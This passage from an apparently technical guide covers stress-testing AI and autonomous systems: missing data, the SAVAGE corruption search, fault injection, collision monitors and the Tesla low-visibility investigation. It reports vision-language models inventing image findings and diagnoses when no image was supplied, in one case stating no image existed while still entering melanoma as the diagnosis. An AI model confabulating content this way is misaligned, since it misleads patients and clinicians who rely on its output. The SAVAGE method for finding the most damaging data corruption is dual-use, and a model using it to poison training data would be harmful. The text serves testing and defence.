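Models trained on images from the web may have seen a test's distortions during training without anyone intending it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a very large web collection and easily found images with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression as ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with these distortions. The team designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as building the picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers.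 Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on these. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, so some do cope with unfamiliar distortions. Because the distortions are artificial, these scores are better evidence of general robustness than of safety in any particular weather.

Training on expected faults is still good engineering, as the fog results show. To learn whether the benefit extends to other faults, a tester can leave whole families of faults, such as every kind of blur, out of training and report scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar faults.

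## Missing data: absent sensors, fields and images

A noisy or biased reading usually still carries some information, but when a reading is missing, the system has only its other inputs and the knowledge that the reading is absent. The danger depends largely on why the reading is missing, so a realistic test has to reproduce the causes of the gaps as well as their number.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

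A hospital model might estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly from the level of lactate in the blood. A high level is a warning sign. Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data. In the table, R = 1 means the lactate result is missing, V stands for the other values in the record, and Z is the patient's true lactate level, whether or not anyone measured it.

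| Pattern | Probability of a gap | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for every patient | The laboratory drops one tube in fifty |
| Missing at random | P(R = 1 given V and Z) = P(R = 1 given V) | Nurses order the test only if the record shows a fever |
| Missing not at random | Depends on Z even when V is known | A doctor skips the test because the patient looks well, and nobody records that impression |

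"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps are random only among patients with the same recorded values. In the last row, patients who look well tend to have low lactate, so the gap depends on the missing value itself.

Testers often delete fields at random, which understates the danger when doctors skip a test because a patient looks well. Suppose that 1,000 patients have dangerously high lactate, and that 800 of them look ill and 200 look well. The model flags every patient whose lactate result it has. Without the result, it still flags 90% of those who look ill, because their pulse and blood pressure are abnormal too, but only 10% of those who look well. If a tester deletes 200 results at random, about 160 belong to patients who look ill and 40 to patients who look well, and the model misses 16 + 36 = 52 of them. If doctors skip the test for the 200 who look well, it misses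 180. Random deletion causes fewer misses because most of the deleted results belong to patients whose other readings are also abnormal.

A model can also learn to associate missing values with lower risk. If most gaps in the training records come from laboratory tests that were skipped because patients looked well, a network that receives a marker for missing values may lower its risk estimate whenever the marker is present. If the laboratory's computer then fails, the marker appears for every patient, and the model may underestimate the risk for the sickest. A thorough stress test therefore includes both values missing because a laboratory test was skipped and values missing because the computer failed.

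Gaps in real records are seldom completely random. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 398 public census tables and tried to predict where each column would have missing values, using the other columns. For 91% of the more than 1,100 columns with gaps, the F1 score was above 0.9. F1 combines the share of gaps found with the share of predicted gaps that were real, and 1 is perfect. Some of these scores may overstate how well the gaps were predicted, since always predicting a gap also gives an F1 above 0.9 in a column that is more than 82% empty. The analysis also cannot show whether gaps depend on the missing values, because those values are unknown.

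### Removal tests

In a removal test, the tester takes inputs away and compares the results with those on complete data:

1. Run the system on complete data and store each output with its confidence. Then run it again on the same data, to learn how often the output changes by itself.
2. Remove one input at a time, at the point where it would really go missing.
3. Remove combinations. A model with 17 vital signs has 136 possible pairs and 131,071 possible combinations of any size, so testers give priority to inputs that could fail together because they share a cable, a power supply or a laboratory machine.
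4. Compare each output with the one on complete data, and record whether the system abstained, answered but flagged the gap, or carried on with undiminished confidence.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) writes M(x, q) for model M's answer to a question q about an image x, and M(∅, q) for its answer to q without an image. If the two answers are the same, they may still be right, because the question alone may be enough to answer correctly. But the user would be wrong to think that the answer came from the image.

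The second run in step 1 can change the conclusion. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, as controllers of simulated cars and drones. The tests replaced camera frames with plain grey, random noise, a frame from another moment or no image at all. One model chose a different action on 77% of the frames when the image was blank, but it also chose a different action 79% of the time when it received the same image twice, so the 77% figure is not evidence that it was using its camera.

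A controller can also score well on complete data without using its camera. In the team's driving simulator, a policy that always slowed down travelled 514 metres on average and crashed in 3.1% of runs. A simple scripted driver that knew every car's true position travelled 445 metres and crashed in 37.5%.

Testers have to remove the input before it reaches any software that fills gaps. Once that software has repeated the last blood pressure reading, the data from a disconnected cuff looks like data from a stable patient, and a monitor that checks for empty fields finds none. Storing the time of the last real reading with each value would let the monitor detect the problem.

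### SAVAGE: searching for the most harmful gaps

Testers who want patterns of missing data with realistic causes usually write them by hand, and may overlook the most harmful ones. SAVAGE, a system by Zhu and colleagues, searches for the most harmful patterns automatically. It damages the training data, runs the full cleaning and training process, and then scores the model on intact records.

SAVAGE describes each possible error in two parts. A dependency graph has arrows pointing to the damaged column from everything that influences the damage. A corruption template then specifies which rows to damage and how. For missing values, the template is

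A* = missing if φ holds and N ≤ p, and otherwise A* = A

where A is the true value, A* the recorded one, φ a condition on the row, N a random number between 0 and 1, and p the probability of a gap. In one of the team's examples, φ selects minority applicants whose loan applications were rejected, and p = 0.95 removes 95% of their repayment records.

The search looks for the condition and probability that give the trained model the lowest score:

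1. Start with conditions on a single column, such as age.
2. For each condition, tune the remaining settings, such as p and the age range. SAVAGE tries some settings, trains a model on each damaged dataset, and then favours settings similar to those that did the most harm.
3. Keep the few most harmful conditions and extend each with one more column, such as age and occupation.
4. Repeat until the harm stops growing or the conditions reach a maximum length.

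The user can limit the share of damaged rows and exclude patterns that could not happen in practice.

The team used seven public datasets, ranging from 442 diabetes patients to 3.2 million loan applications. The others cover income, staff resignations, credit-card default, police frisks and diabetes in India. The table shows results for predicting income with logistic regression, after a cleaning program had tried to repair the gaps. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two middle columns show results for published methods of tampering with training data.

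| Damaged rows | Random gaps, worst of 100 tries | Back-gradient attack | Gradient-cancelling attack | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Random gaps did no visible harm even in half of the rows, but the gaps SAVAGE chose made the model nearly useless in only 10% of rows. Random tests miss the most harmful patterns because those patterns are rare. Of all 5,619 possible dependency graphs for gaps in one column of the resignation data, only 16 lowered the AUC by 0.24 or more.

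On the Indian diabetes data, SAVAGE found a pattern much like the hospital example, removing values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The model's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 with 10% of rows damaged, and to 0.36 with 30%. An earlier benchmark with hand-written patterns had reported 0.88 and 0.87, respectively.

Some standard safeguards also failed. Filling gaps with a column's median was worse than using the mean in all the experiments. Zhu and colleagues explain that removing some values from a yes-or-no column can switch the median from yes to no, but moves the mean only slightly. They also tested conformal prediction, a method that gives a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability, here 95%. After SAVAGE removed values from about a fifth of the rows, the ranges contained the true value only 91.7% of the time.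 A version designed for missing values did so 89% of the time, because it assumes that gaps do not depend on the outcome.

SAVAGE finds a worst case but does not estimate how likely it is, so the user has to judge whether a pattern is realistic. The search also damages only one column with one type of error at a time, so combinations could be worse. It trains a new model for every trial, and the team estimated that searching the full set of loan applications would take 17.8 hours. Searching a 1% sample took under 20 minutes and found patterns that were also harmful in the full data.

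### Medical questions without the image

Removing an entire image is a severe test, and many vision-language models keep answering as if the image were there. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the accompanying scans and photographs. Clinicians also picked 175 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would score 20% on those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

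| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | 175 image-dependent questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 3.4 |

A small drop in accuracy when images are removed is a warning, unlike a small drop under mild corruption, because it means that much of the score with images did not depend on them. The models seem to have relied on familiar combinations of question and answer options. When the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is the safer behaviour. The team asked the models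 to reply only with one of the options, which discouraged refusal, so the results may overstate how often the models would guess in a free conversation.

Later tests found that models still often invent image content when questions have no multiple-choice options. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image and no other instructions. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The medical findings they invented tended to be serious, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to a false diagnosis of an urgent condition.

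The team also found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A removal test should therefore leave the image out without telling the model, as happens when an upload fails.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested newer models with 11,700 requests to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan or image of a skin mole. Most requests included the patient's age, sex and race, in 36 combinations of patient and image type. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations and Claude Opus 4.7 for six, while Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom did so. Every prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes this a harsher test than simply leaving out the image.

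Small changes in wording had a large effect on whether Claude gave a diagnosis. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. In 62 of those 94 melanoma runs, Claude acknowledged in its written explanation that there was no image, but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would pass the diagnosis on. Testers therefore need to try several wordings of each request and check the output that the next program will use.

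### Driving questions without the camera

Driving models show the same problem. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used their DriveBench benchmark to ask 12 models about road scenes, first with camera images and then with black images in their place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about how nearby road users were moving, for the seven models that beat chance with camera images. Each question had three options, so guessing gives about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clear images.

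| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

With clear images, GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL looked equally good, but only Qwen2-VL's answers depended on the image. The questions contained clues, such as which camera had captured a vehicle and where it was in the picture. Models could also do well by guessing common answers. In the source dataset, "going straight" was correct for 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement, so the team rebalanced them.

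More recent work suggests that small open models still have this weakness. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six such models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without an image, the models examined closely either gave confident driving advice or refused inconsistently.

### Losing a camera or a lidar

Whether a car with both cameras and lidar can manage when one of them fails depends on how its software combines their data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compared object detectors on recorded drives after removing all the lidar data or all the camera images. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100.

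| Detector | All sensors | Lidar lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, trained with random sensor loss | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Without lidar, the standard BEVFusion-MIT detected nothing, although all its cameras were working. The model merges data from both sensors into one map of the surroundings and had learned to rely on lidar for distances. Losing the cameras did much less harm. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) likewise found that a clean lidar compensated for a degraded camera.

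Randomly removing sensors during training slightly improved performance without lidar, but lowered the score by more than ten points when all sensors worked. Grace-BEV, the team's redesign, adds a second path that builds the map from camera images alone, and gives it more weight when the lidar data look poor. This raised the score without lidar to 32.8, and slightly improved the normal score. The camera path scored 32.6 on its own, so the redesign recovered about as much performance as the cameras could provide, but this was still less than half the normal score.

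Training also has to include each kind of sensor failure. When the team left out lidar failures but kept camera failures, the score without lidar was only 5.2. Retrofitting existing detectors can have modest effects. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, built an add-on that improved performance with lost cameras by 1.2%.

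Like severe weather, a shared part can affect the camera and the lidar at once. If each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the car loses both on one trip in a million. If they share a power supply that fails on one trip in 10,000, the car loses both about a hundred times as often. So removal tests should include the loss of both, even though no detector can then work and the car has only its fallback.

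### Scoring abstention

When an essential input is missing, abstaining is often the right response, but ordinary accuracy scoring treats it as an error, which is why GPT-4o looked worst on the image-dependent medical questions. In DriveBench, naming the type of image damage in the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for 14 of 15 types. Xie and colleagues found that models given this hint expressed more uncertainty, sometimes answering that they could not judge from the image.

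Leaving abstentions out of the score creates the opposite problem, because a model can then raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. Gangisetty and colleagues, for example, excluded responses they could not read as yes or no. Testers should therefore also report coverage, the share of cases the system answered. De Curtò and colleagues reported both coverage and balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes, for a hazard detector. The detector takes four votes, from two models that each see the original image and a mirrored copy.

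| Rule | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 95.4% |
| Abstain on a tie | 82.4% | 97.3% |
| Answer only if all four votes agree | 64.7% | 99.6% |

Which rule is best depends on what happens after an abstention. If a wrong answer costs c_w, abstaining costs c_a, and the system is right with probability p, it should answer only when

(1 − p) · c_w < c_a, or p > 1 − c_a / c_w

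If a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as harmful as requesting an X-ray again, the system should answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. If abstaining is as harmful as a wrong answer, it should always give its best guess. Abstaining may be nearly that harmful when it means stopping in the fast lane of a motorway. These rules work only if the system's stated confidence is accurate, which the missing-image studies give reason to doubt.

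Tests also need enough complete cases, because a system that always refuses would get a perfect score on a test made up only of missing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that reduced answers based on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The trained models no longer invented findings for blank images, but they also refused to answer for some valid images.

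Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose 1% do, and training cuts invented answers from 60% to 5% of those cases but makes the model refuse 8% of valid images. In 10,000 cases, the training prevents 55 invented answers and causes 792 needless refusals, or about 14 refusals for each invented answer prevented. A radiology department that can resend an image in seconds might accept this more readily than an emergency team waiting for a result.

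Abstention is easier to score when a test offers it as an explicit answer. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes "insufficient evidence" among the permitted answers. But models may not use such an option as intended. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, apparently because it treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer to rule out.

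In some systems, refusing means taking an action, such as stopping. In one of de Curtò and colleagues' simulations, a vision-language model gave a small rover high-level commands, and a conventional controller, which knew where the obstacles were, carried them out. When given blank images, the model commanded a stop at all 5,000 steps. The rover had no collisions but reached none of its 25 goals. On its own, the controller reached 23, also without a collision. Stopping would be sensible for a rover in an empty yard, but not for one blocking a railway crossing.

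## Injecting faults into a running system and testing whether it notices

A self-driving car's detector sends its output to a tracker, which follows each object from one image to the next, then to a planner, which chooses a path, and finally to a controller, which steers and brakes. A score for the detector alone can make the car look safer or more dangerous than it is, because the later parts may amplify or absorb the detector's errors.

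Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of them, and the tracker drops a pedestrian only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given five images in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the tracker keeps the pedestrian through nearly all the misses. But if the misses come in bursts because low sun blinds the camera for half a second at a time, the tracker loses the pedestrian in every burst, even though the detector's score is the same.

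The tracker can also make an error worse if it calculates another car's speed from the change in position between images. If the images are 0.1 seconds apart and one places that car half a metre too close, the calculated speed is wrong by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour, and the planner may brake hard for no reason. Braking then changes what the sensors receive next, an effect that tests on recorded scenes leave out.

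In engineering, a fault is the original cause of a problem, an error is the wrong value it produces inside the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside. Testers use fault injection to find out which faults lead to failures.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

In a campaign, testers repeat the same scenarios many times, usually in simulation, and inject a different fault each time:

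1. Run the scenario without a fault and record what every component does.
2. Choose a fault and a place for it. The fault may be a frozen or noisy sensor, but also a lost message between two components, a changed bit in memory or a program that crashes.
3. Choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts. A camera that freezes for a second may do no harm on an empty road and cause a crash at a junction.
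4. Check whether the fault was active. If the software overwrites a damaged value before reading it, the injection tested nothing.
5. Compare each component's output with the fault-free run, to see how far the error spread.
6. Assign the run to an outcome class.

The table gives an example of each class for a car whose forward radar freezes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Not active | The car is parked, and no software reads the radar |
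| Absorbed | The camera supplies the same information, and the car's path does not change |
| Detected in time | An alarm goes off, and the car slows down safely |
| Detected too late | The alarm goes off when braking can no longer prevent a crash |
| Undetected failure | The car hits the vehicle ahead without any alarm |
| Needless fallback | The car stops on a motorway, although its camera was sufficient |

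The failure rate depends on which runs the tester counts. If 600 of 1,000 injected faults never became active and 20 caused a crash, the rate is 2% of all injections but 5% of active faults. The crash rate on the road also depends on how often each fault occurs. If a fault becomes active once in 10,000 hours of driving and 5% of such faults cause a crash, it will cause about one crash in 200,000 hours.

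Testers can seldom try every fault. Ten types of fault in 20 places, with 600 starting times and five durations, make 600,000 runs for a single scenario. At one minute each, those runs would take about 417 days. Random selection can miss the dangerous combinations, as it can with gaps in data. In 2019, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented DriveFI, which uses a statistical model of a driving system to predict which faults will leave the car too little room to stop. Working with driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, they found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random injections had found none.

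Testers who work on a real vehicle need access to its internal signals. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a test interface for changing sensor readings, injecting software faults and overriding the control software, with safety features such as an emergency stop. It also recommends recording the system's internal picture of its surroundings, which can help testers distinguish a coding error from a broken sensor or too little training data. The guidebook warns that injected faults may not reproduce the full complexity of real conditions.

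A more recent campaign shows how unequal the effects of different faults can be. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated a one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. They ran the same 2,000 scenarios without a fault and under 11 preregistered conditions (fixed and recorded in advance). Five conditions damaged the sensor readings and six changed the car itself. The table gives the number of "brakeable" collisions, which the car could have avoided by braking after the scenario began.

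| Condition | Brakeable collisions in 2,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No fault | 309 |
| Readings 50 milliseconds late | 578 |
| Readings 100 milliseconds late | 969 |
| Noisy readings | 289 |
| 5% of readings missing | 334 |
| 100 milliseconds late, noisy and 5% missing | 1,066 |
| Tyre friction 25% lower / higher | 402 / 317 |
| Mass 20% lower / higher | 305 / 306 |
| Drive and brake torque limits 20% lower / higher | 346 / 309 |

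The system handled most of the missing readings and noise, but a 0.1-second delay tripled collisions. At its normal speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 30 centimetres in that time, more than half its length. A tester who checked only noise and missing readings would have concluded that the car tolerates poor data well.

### Detection rate, false alarms and delay

A fault that the system cannot absorb need not cause an accident if a monitor detects it early enough. Testers use three measures to judge a monitor:

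detection rate = faults that raised an alarm / all faults

false-alarm rate = fault-free cases that raised an alarm / all fault-free cases

detection delay = time of the alarm − time the fault began

The average detection delay can be misleading because missed faults have no delay and are left out of the average. A monitor that immediately detects the easiest tenth of faults and misses the rest would have an excellent average. It is better to report the share of faults detected within a time limit derived from the vehicle's speed and brakes.

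At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers about 56 metres during a two-second delay in detecting a fault. Suppose the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react, travelling another 42 metres, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 27.8²/14, or about 55 metres, to stop. If a stationary lorry is 120 metres ahead when the fault begins, an immediate alarm lets the car stop 23 metres short of it. With the two-second delay, the driver starts braking 23 metres before the lorry, and the car hits it at about 77 kilometres per hour.

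Lowering the alarm threshold usually shortens the delay and raises the detection rate, but it also causes more false alarms, which can outnumber the true ones when faults are rare. If visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, a monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% gives true alarms in 0.95% of minutes and false alarms in 1.98%. About two in three alarms are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A comparison of monitors is fair only if they have the same false-alarm rate.

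### The "Dual Stress" monitor

Chahine and colleagues designed their experiment around such a comparison. Their monitor detects an approaching collision rather than a sensor fault, and it uses numbers that the car's controller already computes. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller works out the best commands for the next 22 steps, or 1.1 seconds, and carries out only the first. The plan should keep the car near its intended speed and lane without violating a safety constraint for each nearby car:

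hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ) · hₖ, where h = (distance to the other car)² − r²

Here r is the distance to keep, 0.6 metres, and γ is 0.35, so the safety margin h may shrink by at most 35% per step. The controller can break this rule, but its calculation heavily penalises doing so.

Solving the problem also gives a multiplier λ for each constraint, which measures how much the plan would improve if that constraint were slightly looser. A large λ means that avoiding that car takes a lot of effort. The dual stress is the weighted sum

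S = Σ 0.95ᵏ · λᵢ,ₖ · Δb

over all nearby cars i and future steps k, where Δb is a constant that corresponds to a small reduction in r. The alarm goes off when S rises far enough above its median over the first ten steps.

S can differ greatly at the same distance. The team staged six pairs of scenes in which a car cut in front of the test car in exactly the same way. S stayed at zero when the next lane was free, but rose to about 14 and set off the alarm when another car blocked that lane.

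The baseline was a set of 15 conventional monitors based on distance and speed. Twelve predicted how close the cars would come if all kept their present speed and direction. The other three used the rate at which the gap was closing, the time to collision and the braking needed. The team tuned every threshold on 500 separate scenarios to catch as many collisions as possible with false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenarios. They then kept the thresholds fixed for all the tests, including the 11 conditions. A warning counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking could prevent the crash.

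Without a fault, the stress monitor gave timely warnings of 213 of the 309 brakeable collisions (69%). The 15 distance monitors together did so for 146 (47%). The stress monitor, the distance monitors or both gave timely warnings of 231 (75%). The table shows how the warnings overlapped and what happened in the two conditions that weakened the stress monitor most.

| Timely warning from | No fault | Readings 100 milliseconds late | Late, noisy and 5% missing |
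|---|---|---|---|
| Stress monitor only | 85 | 192 | 181 |
| Distance monitors only | 18 | 169 | 308 |
| Both or neither | 206 | 608 | 577 |
| All brakeable collisions | 309 | 969 | 1,066 |

In the other nine conditions, the stress monitor alone caught between 23.4% and 27.5% of brakeable collisions, close to the 27.5% it caught without a fault. Its share fell to 19.8% with late readings and to 17.0% with all three sensor faults combined. The distance monitors partly compensated, as the share that only they caught rose from 6% to 17% with late readings and to 29% with the combined faults. This is a good reason to use two monitors that work differently.

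This compensation does not show that the pair was as effective as before. Chahine and colleagues do not say how many of the 577 collisions in the last column drew warnings from both monitors or from neither. They also do not give false-alarm rates for the damaged readings, so the extra warnings may have come with more false alarms. They did not tune the pair as a single monitor, so if each gives false alarms in 10% of harmless scenarios, the two together could give them in up to 20%.

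The preregistered acceptance criterion was easy to meet. It required 95% confidence that the stress monitor was the only monitor to warn in time in more than 0.5% of all scenarios. Without a fault, the result was 4.25%. When readings arrived 100 milliseconds late, it rose to 9.6% because there were three times as many collisions, even though the monitor caught a smaller share of them.

To test whether the warnings were useful, the team reran the 85 scenarios in which only the stress monitor had warned in time, applying full braking as soon as it raised the alarm. This prevented 82 of the 85 collisions. The team has not yet run the matching control of braking at moments without an alarm. A car that brakes at an arbitrary moment before a crossing arrives later, and might miss the other cars for that reason alone. The experiment therefore shows that the alarms left enough time to brake, but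 not how much of the benefit came from their timing.

A warning 0.1 seconds ahead is useful to automatic brakes but not to a human driver. The stress monitor did better than the distance monitors for warning times up to about 0.45 seconds, while the distance monitors did better on threats visible well in advance. The other cars were simulated and never changed speed or direction, which suits the distance monitors' predictions. Real traffic, with full-size cars and real sensors, could change the result either way.

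### Testing fallback and recovery

A timely alarm helps only if the response to it is safe. Chahine and colleagues had the alarm trigger a yielding manoeuvre in a lane-merging scene, and the car yielded safely but gained no extra clearance. When the alarm triggered acceleration instead, the car drove off the road.

For responding to faults, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends runtime assurance, a layer of predictable software around the autonomous system. The layer monitors the system while it runs and can take over to bring it to a safe state. It also makes testing safer, since a team can try riskier manoeuvres with a backup in place. According to the guidebook, the limits of safe operation are hard to define and to check in real time because they depend on many variables at once. The layer itself also needs testing.

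Failure-path testing examines the sequences of events that could lead from a fault to an unwanted outcome. The guidebook's examples include invalid inputs, network failures, crashed programs and memory shortages. For each, testers check that the system records the error, recovers or switches to its fallback, and loses functions gradually. The guidebook advises automating these tests and repeating them after every software change. It also warns that it is hard to map every path in a complex system.

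A plan for a delivery robot might include the following tests.

| Stage | Injected fault | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The forward camera freezes | An alarm within 0.3 seconds |
| Takeover | The camera freezes during a turn | The backup takes control, and the main software's later commands have no effect |
| Safe state | The data link fails while the robot is pulling over | The robot still stops clear of the road |
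| Recovery | The camera works for half a second, then freezes again | The robot does not switch back and forth |
| Monitoring | The monitor itself crashes | The robot treats the lack of a signal as an alarm |

Testers often leave out the last two rows, although both can be dangerous. A robot that resumes as soon as its camera returns may act on a picture that is seconds old. The monitor may also depend on the data or calculations that have failed. For example, when the controller in the "Dual Stress" study finds no valid plan, it produces no multipliers, and the monitor keeps its last value. An attacker may also choose inputs that do not trigger the monitor.

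### The Tesla low-visibility investigation

In many cars, the driver is the fallback, so the alarm has to reach them in time. This is the
 subject of a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires constant supervision by the driver. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it added a monitor, the "degradation detection system", for conditions in which camera visibility is poor.

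The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last step before it closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The analysis's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It describes the problem more narrowly, as the monitor's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

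The documents contain observations, concerns and Tesla's own analysis, which carry different weight.

| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's observations in the crashes it reviewed | The system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash |
| NHTSA's observations in further crashes from Tesla's responses | FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it |
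| NHTSA's concern, still under investigation | The monitor, both in its original form and after an update, fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately |
| Tesla's analysis, as NHTSA reports it | The update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it |
| Unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | When Tesla released the update, and which cars have it |

Tesla began developing that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, but doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Tesla also identified no likely effect in six incidents, and said only that the update might have affected the others, not that it would have prevented them.

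A detection rate cannot be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because investigators started from crashes and so left out drives on which the monitor gave a timely warning. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the missing figures. Some of the requests in its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), closely match the measures a stress test would use.

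| Measure | Information that NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | The time from when an obscured view begins to when the system recognises it |
| Warning time | The times from detection to an alert, and from the alert to FSD switching off |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the monitor |
| Cost of fewer false alarms | Changes that reduced false detections and needless braking, and any effect on correct detections |
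| Sensor range | The greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Amount of use | Monthly mileage in each driving mode |

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less, but it could also make them slower to react. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

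Tesla's position on the investigation is known mainly from the agency's summaries. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's replies has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it. According to NHTSA's closing notice for the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The July letter also quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, its chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether such statements are accurate but has not ruled on them. Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

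Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts, false detections and "Radar Saves Us". At that point, the investigation was still open and the alleged defect had not been confirmed.

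## Adversarial inputs, spoofed sensors and poisoned training data

A random fault rarely occurs at the worst possible moment while also being too small to set off the monitor. An attacker can choose both the timing and the size of a disturbance, so testers who expect attacks have to search for harmful inputs deliberately.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, but may try a transfer attack, which is designed on a similar public model in the hope that it also works on the target.

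| Test | The opponent knows | The opponent can change | The opponent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
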